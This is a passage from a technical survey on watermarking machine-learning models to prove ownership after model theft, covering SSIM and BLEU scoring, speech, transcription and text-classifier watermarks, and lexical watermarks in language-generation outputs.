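The ComMark results show how averaging hides a local change. Yang and colleagues use SSIM for a third purpose, to measure how well a watermark sample passes for an ordinary photograph, so a high score means good concealment. One rival method writes a word such as "TEST" onto the picture. Yang and colleagues say the marks of methods like this are often visually obvious, but its samples score 0.9898 on CIFAR-10. Another rival adds faint random noise everywhere, and its samples score 0.6104. The word scores higher because,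 although it changes some windows a great deal, it leaves most of them alone, while the noise changes every window in the average.

The evidence for SSIM comes from large comparisons with human ratings. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021), including SSIM's co-inventor Alan Bovik, tested thirteen versions of the index. On a set of 982 pictures with nearly 30,000 human ratings, the correlation between the index and the ratings ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a set of 3,000 pictures with 24 kinds of damage, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Venkataramanan and colleagues attribute SSIM's popularity to this performance, its natural definition and the small amount of computation it needs. *Understanding SSIM* concedes that the index often finds the differences a person would find.

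The spread within each range comes from the software, since all thirteen versions scored the same pictures. The versions differ in window shape, how they treat the borders, and whether they shrink large pictures first. Venkataramanan and colleagues call the result a "bendable ruler". Two teams can therefore get different SSIM scores for identical outputs, so an ownership claim that depends on an SSIM threshold should specify the software and its settings as well as the threshold.

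In both picture sets, the viewers rated damaged versions of known originals, such as a photograph after heavy compression. They did not compare unrelated pictures, such as a shoe and a shirt. The evidence therefore supports SSIM as a measure of how well an image generator does its ordinary job, at least when the task is to reproduce a given picture. It provides little evidence about what score an unrelated picture should get, which a verifier needs to know.

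### BLEU-4 counts shared runs of words

BLEU-4 compares sentences. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, designed it to score machine translation quickly and cheaply, as a stand-in for human judges. The candidate is the sentence that the model wrote, and the references are sentences that people wrote for the same input. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the program computes a precision:

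pₙ = n-grams in the candidate that also occur in a reference ÷ all n-grams in the candidate

Simply counting matching n-grams would be easy to exploit. The candidate "the the the the the the the" would have a perfect single-word precision of 7/7 against the reference "The cat is on the mat". Papineni and colleagues therefore cap the credit for each n-gram at the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the precision drops to 2/7.

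The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here c is the length of the candidate and r is the length of the reference closest to it in length. The penalty is needed because a very short sentence can have perfect precision. If the model writes only the first five words of a ten-word reference, all four precisions are 1, but the penalty is e^(1 − 10/5) ≈ 0.37, so the score is also about 0.37.

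Suppose the reference is "on the beach a dog chases a ball at sunset", which has ten words, and the model writes "horse" where the fifth word should be "dog". The wrong word spoils every run that contains it:

| Run length | Runs in the candidate | Runs containing the wrong word | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 10 | 1 | 9/10 |
| 2 words | 9 | 2 | 7/9 |
| 3 words | 8 | 3 | 5/8 |
| 4 words | 7 | 4 | 3/7 |

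The product of the precisions is 0.1875, so one wrong word in ten lowers the score from 1 to the fourth root of 0.1875, or about 0.66. The score also depends on where the error is. If the model's only error is writing "sunrise" for "sunset" as the last word, fewer runs contain the error and the score is 0.88.

Two errors can reduce the score to 0. The caption "on the beach one dog chases a stick at sunset" has eight of its ten words right, but no run of four words matches the reference, so p₄ is 0 and so is the whole product. Some programs add a small correction to avoid this. Papineni and colleagues instead score a whole test set at once. They divide the total matches across all sentences by the total n-grams, so a precision of 0 should be extremely rare. A model's BLEU-4 score is therefore not the average of its sentence scores.

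A high BLEU score is easier to reach with more references, because a run of words counts as a match if any reference contains it. In tests by Papineni and colleagues, the same human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two. They warn against even rough comparisons between scores based on different numbers of references.

That warning applies to captioning, where BLEU-4 measures both usefulness and the watermark. MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, has five human captions for each picture, but there are many other good ways to describe a scene. On watermark samples, the owner normally wants one fixed sentence, which a model can learn to repeat word for word. DeepTracer's victim captioning model therefore scored 0.1589 on ordinary pictures and 0.9377 on watermark samples. The two scores cannot be compared, and the first does not mean that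 16% of the model's captions were right.

### What BLEU misses in captions, and what CIDEr and SPICE add

BLEU-4 does not account for meaning. In the beach caption, replacing "dog" with "puppy" would lower the score exactly as much as replacing it with "horse", because neither word is in the reference. BLEU-4 also gives the same credit for matching "on a" as for matching "red umbrella", although only "red umbrella" describes the particular picture.

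Researchers developed CIDEr and SPICE for captions with these weaknesses in mind. CIDEr also compares runs of one to four words, but it gives less weight to runs that appear in the captions of many pictures in the collection. "Red umbrella" therefore counts for much more than a stock phrase such as "a man in a". CIDEr-D is a version that is harder to exploit with repeated words or odd lengths. SPICE turns each caption into a list of objects, their properties and the relations between them, such as "dog", "ball" and "dog chases ball", and measures the overlap between the lists. It can therefore match captions that describe the same scene in different words, though its score depends little on whether the sentence reads well.

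*Protect, Show, Attend and Tell* (Lim, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports that CIDEr and SPICE agree with human judgement better than BLEU does, citing the papers that introduced those two metrics. Its own tests of a protection scheme for captioning models show that a model's measured usefulness can depend on the choice of metric. On MS-COCO, one protected model scored 0.5% lower than the unprotected model on BLEU-4 and slightly higher on single-word BLEU, but 3.1% lower on CIDEr-D. An owner who reported only BLEU would conclude that protection had almost no effect on the model's usefulness.

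Papineni and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They accept that scores on individual sentences often differ from human judgement, and argue that BLEU needs to match it only on average over a test set. A fluent phrase that differs from all the references lowers every system's score by about the same amount, so the effect should cancel out in comparisons between systems. In their experiment, BLEU ranked three translation programs and two human translators in the same order as ten English-speaking judges did, even with a single reference per sentence.

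This defence applies to ranking systems on the same task with the same references, which is close to what researchers do when they compare a stolen captioning model with its victim. It applies less well to small differences in score. Ten bilingual Chinese-speaking judges found the two human translators too close in quality to rank, though their BLEU scores were 0.1934 and 0.2571.

The fact that BLEU doesn't measure meaning matters less for the watermark, because the owner wants the suspect model to produce particular words, and a paraphrase of the secret sentence would be weaker evidence than the sentence itself. BLEU also gives credit for stock phrases, which is a bigger problem because a clean model might produce "a man in a" for any picture of a man. An owner can reduce this problem by choosing a target sentence that shares few common phrases with ordinary captions, or by also scoring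 the outputs with CIDEr.

### An average of 0.76 is not a success rate

DeepTracer's stolen captioning model scored 0.7635 on watermark samples under the heading "WSR". Very different behaviour can produce a BLEU-4 score of 0.76. If a model repeats the target sentence exactly for 76 samples in 100 and shares no words with it in the other 24, all four precisions are 0.76, and so is the score, provided that the sentences have equal lengths. A model that gets one word wrong near the middle of a thirteen-word target sentence every time has precisions of 12/13, 10/12, 8/11 and 6/10, which also give 0.76, although none of its outputs match the target exactly.

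SSIM has the same ambiguity, and the black background makes it worse. An average of 0.76 could mean that all the outputs roughly resemble the target, or that some are perfect copies and the rest are unrelated pictures. In the second case, the share of perfect copies depends on how high unrelated pictures score. If they score 0, then 76% of the outputs must be perfect. If they score 0.69, as the shoe and shirt do, fewer than a quarter need to be.

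Ratios between these scores are also hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues conclude from the DeepTracer results that stolen models consistently keep more than 80% of the victim's watermark success rate, and they include the SSIM and BLEU-4 scores in that claim. A clean classifier almost never gives the target label, so for classifiers, keeping 80% means that most of the watermark survived. But an unrelated picture can have an SSIM of 0.69, so an image model that had learned nothing of the watermark could seem to have kept about 70% of it.

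Yang and colleagues likewise consider an SSIM of 0.6923, from an image generator that a thief has trained further, sufficient to assert ownership. The score supports that conclusion only in comparison with a clean model, which scored 0.2569 on the same kind of samples.

Counts also make it possible to estimate the risk of a false accusation. The DeepTracer paper treats each watermark sample as an independent trial in which a clean model hits the target label with probability 1 in K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes and 2,000 samples, the chance that a clean model reaches the 20% threshold is practically zero. This calculation can't be applied to a similarity score such as an SSIM of 0.69, because it is not a number of hits and has no corresponding K.

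An owner can still count successes by deciding in advance what qualifies as a match. For captions, a match could be the exact target sentence. For pictures, it could be an SSIM score, computed with named software and settings, above a cut-off that the outputs of several clean models never reach. The share of watermark samples that pass is then the success rate, and the owner can also report the average similarity to show how close the failures came.

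## What changes when the model listens to speech?

Some speech models are still classifiers. A spoken-command model, for example, matches a short recording of one word to a fixed list. An owner can therefore keep the labels and losses used in image-classifier watermarks and needs only a new way to make watermark samples. The usual test dataset is Google's Speech Commands, a collection of one-second recordings of single spoken words. Transcription is harder because the model writes out whatever the speaker says, so there is no short list of classes from which the owner could choose a secret answer.

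Networks take in sound in two forms. A waveform is a long list of numbers that tracks air pressure over time. A spectrogram is a picture of the sound, with time along one side, pitch along the other, and brightness showing loudness.

### Four triggers for spoken commands

Jia and colleagues tested two ways of adding the entangled watermark to recordings of one source word. In the first, they overwrote an eighth of the clip, 0.125 seconds, with a sine curve, which sounds like a pure tone. In the second, they turned the clip into a spectrogram of 125 by 80 values and put a 10-by-10 square in each upper corner, covering 200 of the 10,000 values. They used two corners as a precaution, since a network that reads a sequence step by step can struggle to learn from distant steps. The loss is the same as for images, and the tone and the squares worked equally well.

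A pure tone has nothing to do with the words a thief would use as queries. Lv and colleagues instead build the watermark sample from two commands by averaging their waveforms:

x_wm = 0.5 · x_backward + 0.5 · x_bed

A listener would hear "backward" and "bed" at the same time, each at half its original amplitude, but the secret label is "bird". Overlapping the sources does not seem to weaken the method. On CIFAR-10, blending two photographs in the same way gave 77.72% watermark success on the stolen model, compared with 76.20% for cropping and pasting.

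In the speech version of DeepTracer, Yang and colleagues replace the two-by-two grid of pictures with a sequence of sounds. A voice activity detector, which separates speech from silence, finds the word in each recording. The owner then joins segments from four source classes end to end. Cutting out the silence makes room for all four without overlap, much as shrinking does for pictures. Yang and colleagues do not say how long the joined clip is. If it had to fit the usual one second, each word would get about a quarter of a second, and longer words would lose part of their sound.

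ComMark needs the least redesign, because MP3 compression is the counterpart to JPEG for sound. Yang and colleagues follow the core steps of MP3, which rounds away detail that the ear hardly notices. The mark covers the whole recording, and the words stay the same.

ComMark reports a cosine similarity of 0.9982 between original and compressed recordings as evidence that the change is hard to notice. A value of 1 means that two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. If the similarity was computed on the waveforms, the difference would contain roughly 0.4% of the recording's energy. ComMark reports no listening test, so the figure shows that the signals are close but not that people cannot tell them apart. As with JPEG, honest customers could set off the trigger by accident, because phones and browsers routinely compress speech before sending it. ComMark's false-trigger tests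 used pictures rather than speech.

### What the stolen command models kept

All four designs have been tested on Speech Commands by training a copy of the protected model. For the entangled watermark, the protected model was an LSTM, which processes the sound in order and carries a memory from step to step. For the other three, it was M5, a convolutional network that works directly on the waveform.

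| Design | Network | Words | Attack | Victim accuracy | Victim watermark success | Stolen model accuracy | Stolen model watermark success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled watermarks | LSTM | 10 | Retraining on the victim's answers to its own training clips | 97.50% | 96.49% | 96.83% | 41.65% (±22.39) |
| MEA-Defender | M5 | 35 | Distillation | 82.17% | 100.00% | 82.08% | 68.27% |
| DeepTracer | M5 | Not stated | Knockoff | 83.67% | 100.00% | 81.49% | 86.25% |
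| ComMark | M5 | 35 | Not named | 83.04% | 99.49% | 80.51% | 90.12% |

These copies are accurate enough to be worth stealing. The largest drop in accuracy from victim to copy is 2.53 percentage points, for ComMark. High watermark success is therefore stronger evidence here than in several of the image tests, but the three M5 rows cover only one attack on one network.

The finding that all four watermarks left a trace is much more reliable than the order of the rows. Choosing among ten words is easier than choosing among 35, which probably explains most of the gap in accuracy between the LSTM and the M5 models. The number of words also changes how often a random guess is right. In addition, Jia and colleagues subtract the clean-model rate from their figure, while the others do not.

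The attacks differ too, and the choice of attack strongly affects MEA-Defender's results. On all three image collections where Lv and colleagues compared attacks, distillation left less of their watermark than Knockoff did. The figures were 70.75% after distillation and 85.50% after Knockoff on Fashion MNIST, and 59.20% and 96.20% on a collection of faces from YouTube videos. They used only distillation on speech because they regarded the other two attacks as methods for image classifiers. A Knockoff copy of the speech model might have scored closer to DeepTracer's 86.25%, or above it.

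DeepTracer's own figure benefits from filtering the watermark samples, which added about four points when Yang and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. The ComMark figures are averages over five training runs without such filtering, but Yang and colleagues do not say which attack produced the stolen speech model.

Of the four groups, only Jia and colleagues report a spread for speech, and it is wide. A run one spread below their average would have a watermark success of 19.26%. They estimate that at about that rate the owner needs nearly 100 queries to claim the model with 95% confidence, compared with only about 30 at any rate above 23%. They also tried many training settings on Speech Commands. Many left almost no watermark, though a few gave a strong one with little loss of accuracy. An owner who reuses the settings from an image model could easily end up with almost no watermark.

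Hard labels, which show the thief only the model's top answer, are a further difficulty. Lv and colleagues say that their watermark does not survive them. Many voice interfaces reveal only the top answer, because they just act on the recognised word. DeepTracer held up better on CIFAR-10 photographs, where a Knockoff copy trained on hard labels still gave the secret answer 74.70% of the time. Its speech result is reported without the kind of label the thief received.

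ComMark also covers non-speech sounds, using a small convolutional network on UrbanSound8K, a dataset of ten kinds of city noise such as sirens and car horns. The victim was 77.73% accurate with 97.82% watermark success, and the stolen copy was 75.39% accurate with 91.96% watermark success. The trigger therefore does not depend on features specific to the human voice.

The watermark reduced accuracy more on sound than on pictures. The watermarked victim model's accuracy was 3.10 percentage points lower than a clean model's on Speech Commands and 2.53 points lower on UrbanSound8K, while the largest drop on the four image datasets was 1.67 points. An owner who sells access to the model has to accept this lower accuracy all the time, even if the watermark is never needed.

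### Why a short trigger conflicts with transcription

A command classifier gives one answer for the whole clip, so a tone lasting an eighth of a second can determine that answer, whereas a transcription model has to produce a sentence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Speech Pattern Based Black-Box Model Watermarking for Automatic Speech Recognition* why the triggers of Jia and colleagues do not work for transcription, and propose a watermark for DeepSpeech, an open-source transcription system.

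DeepSpeech uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method for data in which each recording comes with its sentence but without the moment at which each letter occurs. The system slices the recording into short frames. For every frame the network gives a probability to each letter and to a "blank". To get the text, the system merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so the frames "c, c, blank, a, t, t" become "cat". Many different sequences reduce to the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities:

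P(text | x) = Σ_π Πₜ pₜ(πₜ | x)

Here x is the recording, π is a sequence with one letter or blank per frame, and pₜ(πₜ | x) is the probability of that sequence's symbol at frame t. The sum covers every sequence that reduces to the text. Training maximizes the probability of the correct text. Multiplying the frame probabilities assumes conditional independence, meaning that, given the recording, the probability of a symbol at one frame does not depend on the symbols at the other frames.

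Suppose a two-second recording has 100 frames and the speaker says "she opened the door". The owner overwrites 0.125 seconds with a tone and sets a secret sentence as the target. The tone affects about six frames and leaves the other 94 unchanged. Ordinary training pushes those 94 frames towards the letters of "she opened the door", but watermark training pushes them towards the letters of the secret sentence. Chen and colleagues conclude that a network can fit both targets only by transcribing ordinary speech much worse.

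The argument is strongest for a network whose output at each frame depends only on nearby sound. In the formula, however, every pₜ depends on the whole recording x, so a network with memory could carry the effect of an early tone forward to later frames. Chen and colleagues have a plausible reason to avoid short triggers, but they did not train DeepSpeech with one to measure how much accuracy it would lose. The conflict is also specific to CTC. Some transcription systems write the text one piece at a time, each piece depending on those before it, and the owner would need a separate argument for them.

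### Spreading the owner's voice over every frame

Chen and colleagues avoid the conflict by putting the trigger in every frame. The owner records a short clip s of their own voice and repeats it until it is at least as long as the training recording x. If the recording lasts ten seconds and the clip three, the owner repeats the clip four times and cuts off the last two seconds. The result, u′, goes on top of the recording like a second speaker in the background:

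x′ = x + w · u′

w = √(k · Pₓ ÷ Pᵤ)

Pₓ is the average power of the recording, Pᵤ is the average power of the repeated clip, and k is a secret number that sets how loud the added voice is. With k = 0.1, the added voice has a tenth of the recording's power. Chen and colleagues call k the signal-to-noise ratio, although in their formula a larger k makes the added voice louder.

A thief who learned a transcription model's target sentence could have the service replace it with random text whenever it came up. This would affect almost no customers, because the model has millions of possible outputs and customers will almost never say one particular sentence, such as a statement that names the owner. The same attack does not work on an image classifier, because a thief cannot block the answer "frog" without failing on real frogs.

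To prevent this, the owner uses linguistic steganography to hide the same message in several ordinary-looking sentences. A text generator can do this by using the message's bits to choose between likely next words. Where "good" and "great" would both fit, for instance, it might pick "good" for a 0 and "great" for a 1. Anyone with the same generator can then recover the bits from the sentence. Chen and colleagues trained their generator on film reviews and hid a 20-bit message in ten sentences.

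The owner then divides randomly chosen training recordings into ten groups, each with its own voice clip, loudness and target sentence. Chen and colleagues made 8,000 watermark samples this way and continued training an already trained DeepSpeech model on these samples and the unmarked originals. They included the originals so that the model would learn to respond to the background voice and not to the recordings it was added to.

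To check a suspect model, the verifier sends it the watermark samples and compares its transcripts with the secret sentences. If the transcripts are close enough, the verifier decodes the bits from each one, takes the most common message, and compares it with the owner's. A random 20-bit message would match the owner's about once in a million tries.

Using ten sentences makes filtering harder but not impossible. Chen and colleagues point out that a thief who learns some of the sentences still has to find the others. However, all the samples in one group should produce the same transcript, even though the recordings contain quite different speech. A service could notice the test by looking for different recordings that produce the same transcript, without knowing any sentence in advance.

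### How many more mistakes the watermarked model makes

For transcription, researchers usually replace accuracy with an error rate, where lower is better:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the correct transcript

The character error rate is calculated the same way, but with characters instead of words. If the correct transcript is "turn the kitchen light off" and the model writes "kitten" for "kitchen", one word in five is wrong, so the word error rate is 20%. Two of the 26 characters need correcting, so the character error rate is 7.7%. Word error rates are normally higher because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as wrong.

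Chen and colleagues measured word and character error rates on LibriSpeech, a large collection of read-aloud English books, before and after adding the watermark. They report that the word error rate rose from 3.376% to 3.723% and the character error rate from 8.240% to 9.154%, but these labels are almost certainly swapped. If so, the watermarked model gets about 9 words in 100 wrong, compared with about 8 for the original.

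The reported increase of less than 1% in error rates is correct in percentage points, but in relative terms the model makes about a tenth more mistakes of either kind. A customer who corrects transcripts by hand might well notice the difference.

The test for the watermark uses the same two error rates, now measured with the secret sentences as the correct transcripts. A suspect model counts as watermarked if both rates fall below cut-offs, which Chen and colleagues set at 30% and 25%. The watermarked model passed and returned all 20 bits correctly, while three clean models with the same architecture had error rates of 100%.

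### Five attacks, none of which trains a copy

Chen and colleagues consider five attacks by a thief who already has the watermarked model:

| Attack | What the thief does | Evidence that the watermark survives |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on clean speech for 50 passes, at a tenth of the original learning rate | All bits correct |
| Pruning | Sets up to 90% of the weights in the fully connected layers to zero, then retrains for three passes | All bits correct |
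| Overwriting | Adds a second watermark by the same method with a different secret key | All bits correct |
| Filtering sentences | Replaces any output that matches a known secret sentence | Argument only |
| Detecting hidden messages | Trains a program to spot sentences that contain a message | Argument only |

The first three rows are experiments in which the thief has 80% of the test recordings, much less speech than the model was trained on. For the detector, Chen and colleagues instead argue that the thief could not collect enough secret sentences to train it. That seems reasonable when the owner uses only ten.

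The overwriting result is hard to interpret. After the overwriting attempt, the model's transcripts of the owner's samples had a word error rate of 3.08% against the secret sentences, so the owner's watermark was clearly intact. Recordings made with the thief's key had word and bit error rates of 100%. If Chen and colleagues compared those recordings with the thief's own sentences, the second watermark was never embedded, and the test shows little about what a successful one would do. If they compared them with the owner's sentences, the thief may have succeeded, leaving a model that both parties could claim to own. A bit error rate of 100% is odd in either case, because guessing gets about half the bits right. It probably means that the verifier could not decode the message at all.

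A thief who adds a second watermark to a stolen model can dispute the owner's claim to it. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) designed a watermark to prevent this and tested it on speech recognition, among other tasks. The owner builds it into the model during initial training, as a constraint on how the model learns its ordinary task. Anyone who later tries to add a watermark of the same kind ruins the model's accuracy on that task. Chen and colleagues add their watermark to a finished model, so nothing comparable stops a thief from adding another.

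In all five attacks, the thief starts with the victim's weights, which already contain the watermark, so none of them is model stealing. A new network trained only on the victim's transcripts would be unlikely to learn the secret in Chen and colleagues' scheme. The scheme's loss contains no coupling term, the trigger is a voice that the thief does not have, and the target sentences come from film reviews unrelated to the recordings. Transcripts also contain no probabilities, which makes them equivalent to the hard labels that defeated MEA-Defender.

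The DeepSpeech watermark would probably disappear from a stolen model, since watermarks based on abstract images, which are similarly unrelated to the task, mostly disappeared from stolen classifiers. But background voices are common in real recordings, so if the victim responds even slightly to any faint second speaker, some of that response could pass into the transcripts that the thief collects and help the watermark survive.

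### Watermarks in synthetic voices

Speech synthesis works in the other direction, from text to sound. Recent designs mostly mark the generated speech itself. For example, *P2Mark* (2025) hides a string of bits in the weights of an openly released speech generator, so that the speech it produces carries the string. It aims to trace that speech and protect the model's copyright. Anyone can download such a model, so a thief doesn't need to copy it through queries.

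The system in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (2026) is closer to the case of a company that sells access to its model. The protected model takes a text and a sample of the voice to imitate, and as it generates the speech, it embeds a string of bits that is different for each registered user. The owner can then trace a recording to the model and to the account that requested it. This must still work after the recording has been compressed, distorted or cleaned up by software.

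If a thief used such an account to collect training recordings for a rival voice model, an owner who obtained those recordings could use them to identify the account. Identifying the rival model from its own speech would be harder, because the bits would have to survive training. The new network learns to imitate the voice and has no need to reproduce a mark that listeners cannot hear, so training is a much harsher test than compressing or cleaning a single recording.

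## What changes when the model reads or writes text?

A model that sorts texts by topic is still a classifier, so an owner can reuse the losses from the image designs, as with spoken commands. Watermark samples are harder to make for text. Pixels are numbers, so an owner can average two images to get another valid image. Lv and colleagues could likewise average recordings of "backward" and "bed", but no word lies halfway between "bank" and "goal". A network turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an owner could average two of those. But a suspect service accepts only text, and the average would not match any word that the verifier could type.

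Compression fails for a similar reason, because text has no fine detail that people hardly notice. Changing a single word, such as "rose" to "fell" in a report on share prices, can reverse the meaning.

### Joining news stories and deleting small words

For the text version of DeepTracer, Yang and colleagues replace the grid of four shrunken pictures with key content from texts of four classes. They extract it with TextRank, an algorithm from 2004 that finds the most central parts of a text. When TextRank ranks sentences, it links those that share words and gives each sentence i a score:

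S(i) = (1 − d) + d · Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ ÷ Σₖ wⱼₖ] · S(j)

Here wⱼᵢ measures how many words sentences j and i share, adjusted for their lengths, and the sum over k covers all the sentences linked to j. The constant d is usually 0.85. A sentence scores highly if it shares many words with other sentences that score highly. The program starts with arbitrary scores and recalculates them until they barely change.

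Suppose an owner takes the top sentence from each of four news stories, one each about world affairs, sports, business and science. The watermark sample might be: "The two governments agreed to a ceasefire. The visitors won the final on penalties. Shares in the airline fell by nine percent. The probe sent back pictures of a comet." The owner labels this mixture with the secret class, say "Business". Each sentence stays readable, as the shrunken pictures did.

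The usual test data for this is AG News, a collection of news stories in four classes: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. DeepTracer uses four source classes, so it has to use all of them, and there is nothing for its clustering step to select. The secret label also has to be one of the topics in the sample. On CIFAR-10, the label "frog" was plainly wrong for a grid without a frog, but "Business" is correct for about a quarter of the mixture above. Lv and colleagues avoid this overlap by combining World and Sports stories and labelling the result "Business".

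For text, ComMark replaces compression with word deletion. Yang and colleagues use software to tag each word's part of speech, then delete all determiners (such as "the" and "a"), auxiliary verbs, coordinating conjunctions (such as "and" and "but") and adjectives. "The new minister has signed a historic trade agreement and will visit the capital on Friday" becomes "minister signed trade agreement visit capital on Friday". The shortened text is the watermark sample, and the owner gives it the secret label.

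Yang and colleagues argue that these words are few and add little to the core meaning, so deleting them is a covert change. That is fair for the minister's trip but less convincing for IMDB, a set of film reviews they also tested, where the model must decide whether a review is positive or negative. "This slow and clumsy film had a wonderful ending" becomes "film had ending", which removes every opinion. Anyone who reads the sample can also see that words are missing, whereas ComMark's compressed photographs look normal. Yang and colleagues report a cosine similarity above 0.94 between originals and watermark samples on every dataset, but this does not measure whether a reader would notice the missing words.

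Honest customers might set off this trigger too, because headlines and hurried notes often leave out articles and auxiliary verbs. A topic classifier could therefore receive many inputs that partly resemble watermark samples. Yang and colleagues report no test for this in either text or speech.

### What the stolen text classifiers kept

All three watermark designs were clearly detectable in stolen text classifiers. GPT-2, listed in the table, is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

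| Design | Dataset | Network | Attack | Victim accuracy | Victim watermark success | Stolen model accuracy | Stolen model watermark success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTracer | AG News | GPT-2 | Knockoff | 89.96% | 100.00% | 85.73% | 81.70% |
| MEA-Defender | AG News | LSTM, one layer | Distillation | 88.15% | 100.00% | 89.57% | 72.78% |
| ComMark | AG News | LSTM, several layers | Not named | 86.96% | 96.30% | 85.16% | 73.00% |
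| ComMark | IMDB | GPT-2 | Not named | 88.00% | 99.40% | 85.70% | 72.70% |

The copies lost at most 4.23 percentage points of accuracy. The MEA-Defender copy was 1.42 points more accurate than its victim and still gave the secret answer to nearly three in four watermark samples, so a failed copy is unlikely to explain that result. DeepTracer has the highest watermark success but also the largest loss of accuracy. Because the networks and attacks also differ, the table does not show which design is best.

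Stolen text models kept less of the watermark than stolen models for other kinds of data. ComMark's stolen models had success rates of about 73% on both text tasks, compared with above 90% on both sound tasks and 85.14% on video clips. Deleting words is a cruder trigger than true compression, which may explain part of the gap. The IMDB figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the task has only two classes and a clean model already gives the secret label to 48.80% of the samples.

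Adding ComMark's watermark lowered accuracy modestly for honest users, by 1.86 points on AG News (from 88.82% for the clean model) and 1.30 points on IMDB (from 89.30%).

Yang and colleagues also tested ComMark's text models against fine-tuning, which is further training of the victim model itself. After fine-tuning, the AG News model was 89.14% accurate, with 78.89% watermark success, and the IMDB model was 94.40% accurate, with 86.75% watermark success. On both tasks, fine-tuning removed less of the watermark than stealing did, as one would expect when the thief starts from weights that contain it.

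Yang and colleagues used a mild form of the fine-tuning attack. They describe making 100 passes through the data but updating only the network's last layer, which leaves whatever the earlier layers learned about the watermark intact. The IMDB accuracy is also odd, because the fine-tuned model scored more than five points higher than the clean one. Retraining one layer rarely helps a well-trained model that much, so the original models were probably undertrained.

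### Marking what the model writes

Translation and summarisation services return sentences instead of labels, and a thief trains the copy to write the same sentences. *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking* (Zhao, Wang and Li, 2023) gives a theoretical reason for buying answers. To get within a small error e of the best achievable model, a developer with raw data needs a number of examples proportional to 1/e². A thief who trains on answers from a model that the copy can match needs a number proportional to 1/e. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much raw data but only twice as many bought answers.

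Because the thief trains on answers bought from the victim model, the owner can put an output watermark in those answers. The thief then trains on the watermark whatever questions they asked, and the owner does not have to change the victim model's weights.

An older method was to return deliberately wrong answers to a tiny share of queries and later check whether a suspect model repeated the errors. *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022) objects that the owner cannot tell thieves from customers, so it has to store the altered answers for everyone. The paper also objects that checking a suspect service against millions of stored queries is expensive if the service charges for each one.

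### A secret preference between words

He and colleagues instead give the service a consistent habit in its choice of words. For translation into English, the owner prepares the habit as follows:

1. Tag every word in the English training sentences by part of speech and rank the adjectives by frequency. He and colleagues chose adjectives because nouns and verbs change form, which makes clumsy replacements more likely.
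2. Starting with the most frequent adjective, look up its synonyms in WordNet, a large dictionary of word relations, and take the last M on the list, which are meant to be the least used. Skip the word if it has fewer than M synonyms.
3. Continue until the list is long enough.
4. For each adjective, put the word and its M substitutes in a row and feed the row to a secret hash function, which turns it into a fixed but unpredictable whole number. Divide that number by M + 1, and the remainder picks the word to use.

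Suppose M is 1 and the row is "great, outstanding". If the hash gives 7, the remainder after dividing by 2 is 1, which picks the second word because counting starts at 0. From then on, the service writes "outstanding" wherever the model would have written "great", for customers and thieves alike. If the hash had given 8, "great" would have stayed.

A second version uses spelling. The hash determines whether the service uses the American or British form of each word, so the service might always write "colour" but always write "center". Few people mix the two systems this consistently.

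To test a suspect model, the owner sends it a set of inputs and collects all the words in its output that are on the secret list, whether as originals or as substitutes. The hit rate is the share of these that match the owner's choice. He and colleagues assume that an innocent model would match with probability p = 1/(M + 1). If k of n listed words match, they calculate:

P = 2 × min[Pr(X ≥ k), Pr(X ≤ k)], where Pr(X = i) = C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

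C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i words out of n. P is a p-value, the probability that an innocent model would give a result at least this far from chance. If 17 of 20 listed words match and M is 1, P is about 0.003. If M is 2, each match is less likely by chance, so P for the same 17 matches falls to about 0.000006.

In the main experiments, the victim and the copy were both Transformers, the standard design for language models, and the thief used the victim's training inputs as queries. The table shows results for German-to-English translation and news summarization. BLEU scores here run from 0 to 100. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a human-written one, in the same order but not necessarily side by side.

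| Mark | Hit rate, translation | BLEU | Hit rate, summaries | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Near chance | 30.3 | Near chance | 35.0 |
| Spelling | 1.00 | 29.8 | 1.00 | 34.8 |
| One substitute per adjective | 0.87 | 30.2 | 0.81 | 34.2 |
| Two substitutes per adjective | 0.92 | 30.1 | 0.91 | 34.6 |

The copied models learned the watermark almost completely. With two substitutes, the p-value was below 10⁻⁸ for translation and below 10⁻¹² for summaries. With four, the p-value for translation fell below 10⁻¹⁵. A version of the test also succeeded on image captions. The quality scores fell by at most 0.8 points.

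These scores don't reflect some damage that a reader would notice. He and colleagues print a summary from a copy that contains the phrase "a outstanding deal of individual variability". The hash had replaced "great" with "outstanding" without accounting for the idiom "a great deal" or the article before it, and the copy had learned to make the same error. One such phrase barely changes ROUGE-L, but a paying customer may care about it.

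The p-values also rest on the doubtful assumption that an innocent model is equally likely to write "great" or "outstanding". If the hash happens to keep "great", an innocent model that writes "great" 19 times out of 20 gets a p-value of about 0.00004. On a long list, the hash keeps the common word in some cases and replaces it in others, so the errors should partly cancel. The unmarked models in the experiments scored near chance, with p-values above 0.1. But a few common adjectives can dominate a short sample, and each task had only 200 test items. An owner should check the list against several clean models before accusing anyone.

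### What survives other queries and other training data

A thief may not have text like the victim's training data. He et al. therefore stole the translation model twice more, once with 250,000 sentences from another translation collection and once with 2.1 million sentences from legal documents. The hit rates were 0.89 and 0.90, close to the 0.92 in the original test, with p-values below 10⁻⁹. The watermark uses common adjectives, so it appears in nearly any kind of text.

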